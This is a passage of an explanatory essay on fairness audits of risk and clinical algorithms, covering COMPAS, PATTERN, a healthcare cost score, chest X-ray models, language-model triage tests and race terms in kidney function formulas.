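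ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters assembled those data. They obtained the scores of 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide on pretrial release. They then searched court records up to April 2016 for new offences, matching people by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

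A person counted as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing court did not count. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and ProPublica treated medium and high together as a flag. It cited the user guide from Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, which noted that supervision agencies take more interest in both of those levels than in low scores. The final sample had 7,214 people, including these 6,150:

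| | Low score | Medium or high score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |

ProPublica compared COMPAS error rates for Black and white defendants who had the same outcome. Among defendants with no new arrest, the false positive rate was 44.8% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those with a new arrest, the false negative rate was 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants. The separate COMPAS score for violent crime had a similar gap, with false positive rates of 38.1% for Black defendants and 18.5% for white defendants. Counting only scores of 8 to 10 as a flag lowered the general score's false positive rates to 16% and 5%, a smaller gap in percentage points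 but a larger ratio.

The reporters also tested whether differences in criminal record explained the gap. Their regression estimated the chance of a medium or high score from race, age, sex, prior offences, the type of charge and whether the person later reoffended. With the other factors held equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. ProPublica's coefficients imply that a man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest had about an 18% chance of a higher score if he was white and a 26% chance if he was Black. But COMPAS also uses questionnaire answers that the regression left out, and these could explain some of the difference.

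### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe published a 37-page critique. Its main measure used the same table but grouped defendants by score and then compared their outcomes. Among flagged defendants, 37% of Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41% of white defendants (349 of 854) had no new arrest. A flag was therefore correct 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% of the time for white defendants, which is approximate predictive parity. Although flags were slightly more accurate for Black defendants, low scores were less accurate for them. Among people with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest.

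Both sets of numbers are correct, and Chouldechova's identity connects them. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. That ratio is the product of three others:

- The odds of a new arrest were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants.
- COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and 52% of the white defendants who did, a ratio of 1.38.
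- Flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which multiplies the result by 0.85.

Some gap in false positive rates would have remained even with exact predictive parity and equal false negative rates, so Northpointe was right that base rates affect the comparison. But the gap is still real for the 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged but who were not arrested again.

In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica wrongly claimed that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. It based this on each group's likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders flagged with a higher score divided by the share of non-reoffenders flagged with one. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. But it measures only how much a flag raises the odds of reoffending, and Black defendants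 started with higher odds. A flag raised the odds of a new arrest from 0.65 to 1.45 for white defendants and from 1.06 to 1.70 for Black defendants. ProPublica's own table shows that 63% of flagged Black defendants reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants.

Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar who studied the rhetoric of the dispute, lists the choice of error measure first among the strategies used.

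### The reanalysis by Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel

The criminal justice researchers Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel then tested the same data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, using the definition of bias in a professional standard, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Under that definition, analysts check whether a given score predicts the same result in every group, which is essentially calibration within groups. The researchers used the full range of scores from 1 to 10, which matters because the "low" category combines people who scored 1 with people who scored 4.

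In their sample of 5,278 Black and white defendants, the AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. They then predicted new arrests from age, sex, race and the COMPAS score. Each extra point on the score raised the odds of a new arrest by about 30%, with nearly the same increase for both races. With the score included, being Black multiplied the odds by 1.09, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Their regression tested for racial differences in outcomes among defendants with the same score, whereas ProPublica's had tested for differences in scores among defendants with the same later outcome. The two regressions therefore gave different results for the same reason as the two readings of the table.

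The results for violent crime are less reassuring. Among people with high violence scores, 47% of Black defendants and 38% of white defendants had a new violent arrest. In the regression, the odds of a new violent arrest were 1.24 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Flores and colleagues reported no evidence of bias because the difference was not statistically significant, but failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists, particularly for a less common outcome. If the difference was real, COMPAS understated the violence risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants, the reverse of what ProPublica's headline suggested.

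Flores and colleagues also criticized ProPublica for claiming, from a result with a p-value of 0.0578, that the gap in risk between high and low scorers was smaller for Black defendants. That p-value is above the usual cut-off of 0.05 even though the sample had more than 10,000 people, so the criticism seems fair. Another of their objections was that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scores for people on probation, not for defendants awaiting trial. This is a better argument against Broward County's use of the scores than against the audit, since ProPublica tested the scores on the people the county was scoring.

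### An error in the data

All of these analyses used data that ProPublica had processed incorrectly. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the dates when defendants were scored. ProPublica's records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have had two full years of follow-up. ProPublica kept the people in this group who had been rearrested but removed the rest, so its two-year file wrongly included 998 reoffenders.

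Removing them lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effect on the fairness measures depends on which one an auditor uses:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Low scorers with no new arrest | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

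ProPublica's central finding still holds when the 998 extra reoffenders are removed. The false positive rate cannot change, because it is calculated only from people without a new arrest, and ProPublica had selected those correctly. The false negative rate barely changes, because 62% of the extra reoffenders had medium or high scores, compared with 63% of the others.

Only the results on Northpointe's measure, predictive value, get worse after the correction. Close to half of flagged defendants had no new arrest, and the gap in predictive value between the races grew from about four points to six. Northpointe, Flores and colleagues, and many computer scientists had all used ProPublica's files without noticing the problem. Among computer scientists, the files had become a standard dataset for testing fairness methods. The base rates of 51% and 39% in Chouldechova's paper match the uncorrected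 ones.

The argument over Black and white defendants also drew attention away from other groups. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with high COMPAS scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with high scores. This clearly fails the calibration standard that COMPAS's defenders favoured, and a judge who relied on the label would overestimate a woman's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) studied how a widely used pretrial tool performed for Hispanic defendants, another overlooked group.

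### What the First Step Act requires of PATTERN

Nobody had required an audit of COMPAS in Broward County, but the First Step Act requires the Department of Justice to review PATTERN every year and publish the results. Reviewers must examine the tool's accuracy and "racial and ethnic neutrality", and whether prisoners can change their scores while in prison. The Act also calls for any disparities they find to be "reduced to the greatest extent possible".

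A PATTERN score affects how soon a prisoner can leave. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes. They earn five more if their risk does not rise over two assessments in a row and PATTERN rates them minimum or low risk on both of its scales, one for any reoffending and the other for violent reoffending. A false positive can therefore deprive a prisoner of up to five days of credit for every 30 days of participation.

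The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year ending September 2019. The reviewers calculated what each person's PATTERN score would have been and looked for new arrests over the next three years. For general recidivism, they also counted any return to federal custody.

They tested neutrality in three ways. They compared AUCs across five racial and ethnic groups, and they compared predictive values and error rates between people at medium or high risk and everyone else. They gave priority to the third test, which they call differential prediction. This test uses the same kind of regression as Flores and colleagues and estimates how much more or less likely members of each group are to reoffend than white people with the same score.

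### What the reviews found

PATTERN ranks people better than COMPAS does. Its overall AUCs after three years ranged from 0.745 to 0.776. On the men's general scale, the AUC was 0.80 for white, 0.77 for Hispanic, 0.75 for Black and 0.73 for Native American men. Each group's AUC measures only how well the scores rank people within that group, not whether the group's scores are all too high.

Men with the same general score reoffended at different rates depending on their race. Compared with white men, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend, Hispanic men 4.3 points less likely and Asian men 9.3 points less likely, so the score overstated these groups' risk relative to white men's. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely to reoffend than white men. On the violence scale, Black men, however, were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a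 new violent arrest.

The review's counts for men show what this means at each risk level. These are the shares with the outcome within three years:

| Scale and risk level | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| General, medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| General, high | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |
| Violent, low | 9% | 12% | 9% | 12% |
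| Violent, medium | 19% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Violent, high | 32% | 43% | 35% | 38% |

A Native American man at "low" general risk was about as likely to reoffend as a Black man at "medium" risk, but only the Native American man could qualify for the extra credit.

The general scale also fails the test that ProPublica applied to COMPAS. Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN placed 41% of Black men and 19% of white men at medium or high risk. Defenders of COMPAS could reply that its flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, but PATTERN's flags were less reliable for Black men, since 66% of those flagged reoffended, compared with 72% of flagged white men. The National Institute of Justice cites the impossibility theorems, but they do not explain this result. Under those theorems, a designer can still achieve calibration by giving up equal error rates, and PATTERN's general scale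 has neither.

Comparing average scores can mislead because groups with similar averages can reoffend at different rates. White, Black and Hispanic women had nearly the same average general score (20.3, 20.5 and 19.5), but their reoffending rates were 34%, 27% and 28%. At the same score, Black women were 7.9 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white women, and Hispanic women were 4.4 points less likely.

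Earlier versions of PATTERN had the same overstatement of risk, and it has been getting worse for Black prisoners. The first formal review, published in January 2021, found errors in the tool's scoring, and the government adopted a rebuilt version, 1.3, in April 2022. The Attorney General also changed the cut-offs between the general risk levels that year, which reduced the tool's racial impact but did not change what a given score meant for each group. The overstatement for Black women rose from 6.9 points among those released in 2018 to 7.9 among those released in 2019. For Hispanic men, it fell from about 6 points to just over 4.

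No single adjustment would fix this, because Black men's general scores are too high and their violence scores too low, relative to white men's. Correcting both would move some men into the lower-risk group on one scale and out of it on the other. Giving each race its own points or cut-offs would be easy to calculate, but it would make the treatment of prisoners depend explicitly on race. The reviewers say there is no simple solution, and in 2023 they added a statistician, Greg Ridgeway, to help look for a solution.

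Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) published similar findings in a journal article, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*. PATTERN predicted reoffending well in all five groups but overstated it for some and understated it for others. They call their study the first external validation, but Labrecque and Hester were also the consultants on the government's review, so it adds little independent confirmation.

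The First Step Act calls for a review of PATTERN every year, but in January 2026 the newest one on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page was still the August 2024 review. That month, *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, concluded that the system for assessing prisoners' risk needed improvement. The Bureau accepted all six of the report's recommendations, several of which were about collecting better data. In May 2026 the Bureau issued new rules on assessments and incentives, *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026).

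### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

ProPublica, Northpointe, Flores and colleagues and the government's reviewers all judged predictions against arrests, though they disagreed about much else. Some people commit crimes but are never arrested, because the police don't learn of the offence or don't act on it, and the police also arrest some innocent people.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people, A and B, behave identically, and 400 people in each group commit a crime. Police arrest 200 of the offenders in group A and 100 of those in group B. A score that gives each person their group's arrest rate would be 0.2 for everyone in group A and 0.1 for everyone in group B, and an auditor who compared it with arrests would find it calibrated. A court that detained people scoring above 0.15 would detain everyone in group A and nobody in group B, despite their identical conduct.

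Leaving aside wrongful arrests, the relationship at any given score is

share arrested = share who offend × share of offenders whom police arrest

A score that is calibrated for arrests is also calibrated for crime only if offenders in both groups are equally likely to be arrested. If police caught half of offenders in every group, the score would understate everyone's risk of offending by the same proportion, and comparisons between groups would still be sound.

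Error rates have the same weakness. In the example, 300 of the 900 people in group B with no arrest did commit a crime. If the score flagged any of those 300, an auditor would wrongly count them as false positives. Better prediction does not solve this problem. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely year after year, its residents will have both longer records and more new arrests, and a score based on those records will look accurate. Criminal history can add up to 40 points to a man's general PATTERN score, and medium risk begins at 40. In the review, 12% of the Black men were in the lowest category for criminal history, compared with 33% of the white men. The data cannot show how much of that difference reflects conduct and how much reflects enforcement.

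The size of the problem probably depends on the offence. Victims can report a robbery or an assault, but police usually discover drug possession by stopping and searching people, so drug arrests depend heavily on whom they search. Surveys that do not rely on police records support this distinction. Black and white Americans report using illegal drugs at broadly similar rates, but their arrest rates for drug offences differ much more. For serious violence, the racial make-up of the offenders victims describe in the National Crime Victimization Survey is closer to that of the people police arrest. These comparisons cover the whole population, however, and the pattern could be different among people with the same risk score.

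This is a limited reason to trust the results for violent crime more than the general ones. ProPublica used the FBI's list of violent crimes, which covers killings, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. The PATTERN reviewers' category also includes weapons offences, and police often find weapons the way they find drugs. At the high level of PATTERN's violence scale, 43% of Black men and 32% of white men had a new violent arrest. If an offence by a Black man were about a third more likely to end in arrest than one by a white man, the two groups would have offended at the same rate, and the apparent understatement of Black men's risk would disappear.

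The same reasoning strengthens the finding of bias for the general scale. Black men had fewer new arrests than white men with the same score. If police were also more likely to arrest Black men for a given offence, the gap in actual offending must be larger than the 6.6 points in the review. Neither ProPublica nor the PATTERN reviewers reported drug arrests separately, so their results cannot show how much drug enforcement contributes.

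The Bureau of Prisons is working with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure new convictions instead of new arrests. This would exclude arrests that prosecutors or courts later reject, but it would still miss offences that police never discover, and any bias in charging or plea bargaining would remain. As of the 2024 review, nobody knew when the conviction data would be ready or whether PATTERN could use them.

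### Scores, decisions and missing outcomes

With good records, an auditor can measure how often people with a given score have a recorded outcome and whether that rate differs between groups. If the data are released, other researchers can check the work, as Barenstein did with ProPublica's. But these outcome rates don't show whether the score changed anyone's treatment. ProPublica had no measure of what Broward County's judges would have done without COMPAS. Its 805 false positives are people with a medium or high score and no new arrest, and some of them may have been released as quickly as they would have been without the score. Barenstein notes that it is unclear how much judges relied on the score in setting bail, though a 2018 study by the economist Bo Cowgill found a noticeable effect at the boundaries between risk levels.

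The PATTERN reviews have a related limitation. Everyone in the 2024 review left prison before the tool came into use in January 2020, so none of them had earned or lost credit because of a score. The next group, released in the year ending September 2020, would be the first to include people whose scores had affected their release, but their follow-up period includes the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020, which may both have changed whom police arrested.

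## Audits of algorithms that allocate medical care

Auditors of COMPAS and PATTERN could compare the scores only with criminal justice records. Hospital records contain diagnoses and blood tests, so auditors of a medical score can check it against patients' illnesses as well as the outcome its designers chose to predict. The best-known audit in healthcare made both comparisons and got opposite results.

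### A score for choosing patients who need extra help

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply such scores to about 200 million people a year.

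The data covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The score drew on a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent information to the patient's doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit from enrolling.

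At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. This count includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, so it probably understates the gap if Black patients saw doctors less readily when ill. Laboratory tests and vital signs, which don't depend on a diagnosis, also showed worse health among Black patients than among white patients with the same score. Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the previous few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in death rates and the blood sugar gap a 30% difference.

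### Calibrated for cost, miscalibrated for illness

The score was built to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and it was close to calibrated for costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

A score that predicts cost accurately can still be a poor measure of illness if the same illness leads to different spending. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of care for a white patient and $2,000 for a Black patient. A prediction of $10,000 is then correct for a white patient with four conditions and for a Black patient with five. In the hospital's data, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. A more accurate prediction of cost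 would reproduce this difference.

Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the lower spending. Poverty can make it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, even for people with insurance. Black patients may also trust the health system less, or doctors may treat them differently. The researchers cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or white doctor and found that those with a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

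Auditors using other fairness criteria would have missed the score's bias against Black patients. The formula left race out, so it satisfied the criterion that race not be used as an input. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those scoring above the 97th percentile, so the score selected roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. An auditor who checked only for equal selection rates would have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

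Obermeyer and colleagues knew that the criteria conflict and chose calibration for illness because the programme exists to help people with complex health needs. Their choice assumes, as health systems also do, that the sickest patients benefit most. If nurses can do more for someone with three manageable conditions than for someone with five advanced ones, neither cost nor illness is the right target. The score's maker also had a reason for choosing cost, since these programmes are partly meant to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used scores, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

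### The estimate of 46.5%

To measure how the disparity affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated a score without it. They compared white patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it and swapped the two where the Black patient had more chronic conditions, continuing until patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The sample contained about 100,000 yearly patient records, so about 3,000 would be selected, and the number from Black patients would rise from roughly 530 to 1,400.

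The figure is the share of selected patients who are Black, although the paper's abstract describes the change as an increase in "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which could be read as nearly half of Black patients getting help. A hospital should expect a lower figure from a better score, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance. It also replaced white patients only with Black patients, so sicker white patients below the threshold stayed out.

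The team's experiments with other targets are a better guide. They trained three new models in the same way, again without race, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
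| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the algorithm from predicting total cost to predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. These patients accounted for about 40% more of the illness and about a quarter less of the cost than those selected by total cost. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergencies could reasonably choose to predict avoidable cost, which gives a Black share between the other two.

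Doctors' reviews corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients at each score level but picked them at random, 18.3% would have been Black. Picking the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each level would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the maker, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers changed the algorithm to predict an index of health and cost instead of cost alone, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

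This test showed that the same data and methods could produce a large improvement, but health systems still had to adopt it. In the Commonwealth Fund's 2023 interview *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer supported using algorithms to direct help to patients early but said many of those in use for this purpose still had a "huge bias". He discussed the industry's progress since 2019 in the KFF podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026).

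### Missed disease in chest X-rays

The usual complaint about diagnostic models is that they miss disease more often in some groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) was an early large audit. The researchers trained image models on three public datasets, separately and combined, with a total of 707,626 X-rays from 129,819 patients. One of the labels the models predicted was "no finding", meaning that the image showed no disease. The researchers measured how often the models gave this label to patients who were ill. They call this error a false positive for "no finding", which is a false negative for disease. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to see first would make those patients wait.

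In data from a Boston hospital, the only dataset that included race and insurance, the models missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate of missed disease was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. In a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, however, the models missed disease more often in men and in patients over 80. The result for patients over 80 is weak because it is based on only 37 test images with the "no finding" label.

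Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that the models therefore aren't simply less reliable for those groups, since random errors would raise both rates. But different base rates could explain part of the pattern. In the two-group table, group B had a lower base rate, more missed cases and fewer false alarms, although the scores were perfectly calibrated. The paper's figures on predictive value fit this explanation, because among patients the models labelled "no finding", women and younger people were less likely to be ill than men and older people.

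An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 200 of 1,000 younger patients are ill and the model misses 80 of them, while 600 of 1,000 older patients are ill and it misses 120. The false negative rate is 40% for the younger group and 20% for the older one. The model clears 800 younger patients, of whom 10% are ill, and 400 older patients, of whom 30% are ill. Ill younger patients therefore have more reason to complain of being missed, even though a clear result is less reliable for older patients.

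Another weakness is the disease labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports. If a radiologist missed a disease, the dataset may list that patient as healthy, and a model that repeated the mistake would be scored as correct. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite research that found doctors underdiagnose some of the same groups, so the audit may have underestimated how much disease the models miss in them.

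### Corrections at a new hospital

Later researchers found ways to shrink these gaps, at least in the data they used for training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on the Boston data and tested them on data from Boston and elsewhere. Some of their training methods gave more weight to under-represented groups. Others penalised a model if the features it extracted from an image revealed the patient's race, age or sex. Uncorrected models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best corrections closed this gap with almost no loss in AUC.

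But for the "no finding" label, models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 across age groups and −0.64 across races. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem predicts a conflict of this kind, and these were models that doctors might plausibly use.

The corrections also often failed to carry over to other sites. Yang and colleagues tested whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere, using 16 combinations of a disease label and a patient characteristic. In five combinations, the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be *less* fair than the others elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age to −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and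 race. Overall accuracy carried over much more consistently, so a hospital that buys a model has more reason to trust the seller's accuracy figures than its fairness figures. The hospital has to test the model on its own patients to know how often it misses disease in each group.

Yang and colleagues found that the models whose features revealed the least about patients' demographics were often the fairest in new places, which can guide the choice of a model before that check. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, added artificial images of underrepresented conditions and groups to the training data and reported fairer results in new settings. The problem persists in newer and larger models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on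 both images and text, and reported that the rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

### Identical cases with different patients

Auditors can test language models more directly by changing only the description of the patient in a case and comparing the recommendations. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a press release from New York's Mount Sinai hospital system, describes an audit in which researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models suggested CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and suggested no further tests more often for those described as low-income.

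*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) connects its version of the word-swap test to counterfactual fairness, the criterion that Kusner and colleagues proposed. But swapping the word for a patient's race leaves the rest of the record unchanged, so the test shows only whether the model uses the recorded race. The cost score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score. It would have passed the test even though it gave sicker Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients.

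Wang and colleagues had five families of models rate the urgency of 120 real emergency cases on a five-level scale. Changing "White" to "Black" altered the rating by at least one level in between 6.2% and 10.6% of readings, depending on the model. Most changes made the Black version more urgent. Meta's Llama rated it more urgent 99 times and less urgent 11 times, while for Microsoft's Phi-4, the most even of the five, the counts were 63 and 26. The models matched the ratings in the hospital's records about equally well for both versions, so an audit that only compared accuracy would have missed these changes.

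Language models also change their answers even when the case is the same. A study cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found that one clinical model chose a different action in 8.7% of repeat runs. Wang and colleagues' rates are close to that, so the rates alone are weak evidence of racial bias. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random variation would favour each race about equally often. Still, each model's 1,440 readings came from the same 120 cases, so a few unusual cases could account for many of the changes.

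Hospitals may also use a team of several copies of a model, which exchange assessments of a case before reaching a decision. Wang and colleagues tried four ways of organising such a team with each of the five models. In all 20 combinations, the average decision was more urgent for Black patients, though the gaps were small, at most 0.07 of a level. Telling the team to be fair did not help. Removing demographic words before the final decision did not help either, because the earlier ratings already reflected the patient's demographics. The gap shrank when team members were given different versions of the patient and then exchanged assessments.

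Young and Matthews, by contrast, found no clear racial or sex bias in pain care, an area where US doctors have long undertreated minority patients. They tested 17 models on 56 written cases. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while others only suggested them through a name. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man showed a statistically significant difference. On the 50 cases written by clinicians, nearly all differences in rated pain were smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker. The smaller of their two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid.

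The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The models offered the white male patient the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. Two hospitals using different models could therefore treat the same patient very differently, even if each model passed a word-swap test.

These audits are compatible, since a model could treat race differently in triage and in pain care, and Young and Matthews did not vary income. They also do not establish which differences are harmful. A more urgent rating helps the patient who gets it but can make someone else wait longer. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), an audit of models for children's emergency care, therefore separates ratings that are too low from ratings that are too high. A model's response to race is also not necessarily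 an error if race carries medical information, a question that also arises for formulas with an explicit race term.

### Unmet need and needless detention

ProPublica and the X-ray auditors both compared error rates among people with the same actual outcome. ProPublica objected mainly to false flags, which can lead to jail, while the X-ray auditors objected mainly to missed disease, which can leave patients untreated.

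Like the defenders of COMPAS, Obermeyer and colleagues compared outcomes among people with the same score. Flores and colleagues had used this test, calibration, to argue that COMPAS was fair, while Obermeyer and colleagues used it to show that the cost score was not. Calibration can therefore support either side of the argument, and the result depends heavily on the target variable.

The two kinds of proxy are also biased in opposite directions, though both can put a group at a disadvantage. Heavier policing makes a group look more dangerous, while poorer access to care makes it look healthier.

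Audits in both fields give less attention to the people who would lose out if an algorithm were corrected. In Obermeyer and colleagues' simulation, each Black patient who gained a place in the programme replaced a white patient who had fewer chronic conditions but might still have been ill enough to benefit.

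## Studies of removing race from medical formulas

Many older medical formulas used race, unlike the cost score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited. A laboratory or doctor entered the patient's race, and the formula raised or lowered the result by a set amount, a practice known as *race adjustment*. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions moving away from such formulas. Removing the race term satisfies the criterion of leaving race out, but it can make a formula do worse on other criteria, and it leaves some patients worse off.

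### How the kidney formula used race

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid a person's kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. A healthy young adult has a GFR of around 100, and a GFR below 15 means the kidneys are failing. Doctors can measure GFR by injecting a substance and tracking how fast it leaves the blood. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024) note in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* that this is too complex and costly for most care. Laboratories instead estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The estimate is called eGFR.

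Creatinine comes largely from muscle, so a muscular person with healthy kidneys can have a high level. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) traces the race term to a 1999 equation, whose developers justified the term by saying that Black people have more muscle on average. That equation raised every Black patient's estimate by 21%, and a 2009 replacement, CKD-EPI, raised it by 16%. Obayemi and colleagues call the muscle explanation a misconception. Even if it is wrong, Black and white patients with the same creatinine could still differ in average GFR for some other reason, and only measurements can show whether they do.

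For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, the 2009 equation, which QxMD's *eGFR using CKD-EPI* gives in full, comes to

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new version without race. According to the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)*, the same man's estimate is now

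eGFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The developers did not just delete the last term. They fitted the whole equation again without race, which changed the other numbers slightly. Take a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL, four times 0.9:

| | 2009, recorded as Black | 2009, not recorded as Black | 2021, any race |
|---|---|---|---|
| His estimated GFR | 21.5 | 18.6 | 19.7 |
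| Creatinine at which he reaches 20 | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.56 |

US patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney from a deceased donor once their estimate is 20 or below, or when they begin dialysis if that happens first. Under the 2009 equation, this man would not yet qualify if his record listed him as Black, although a white man of the same age with the same blood test would. Under the 2021 equation, both qualify, but the white man qualifies slightly later than he used to because his creatinine has to reach 3.56 instead of 3.39.

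The race term delayed a Black patient's transplant listing longer if his kidneys were failing slowly. When this man's creatinine reached 3.56, the 2009 equation would have given him an estimate of 21.8. If his estimate then fell by one point a year, he would have waited almost two years to reach 20. At three points a year, he would have waited about seven months. Obayemi and colleagues cite earlier modelling that estimated a median delay of 1.9 years. Healio's *Black patients coded nonblack in GFR estimation waitlisted earlier for kidney transplant* (2021) reports a cohort study by Chi Chu and colleagues that also linked the race term to later listing.

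### Restoring lost waiting time

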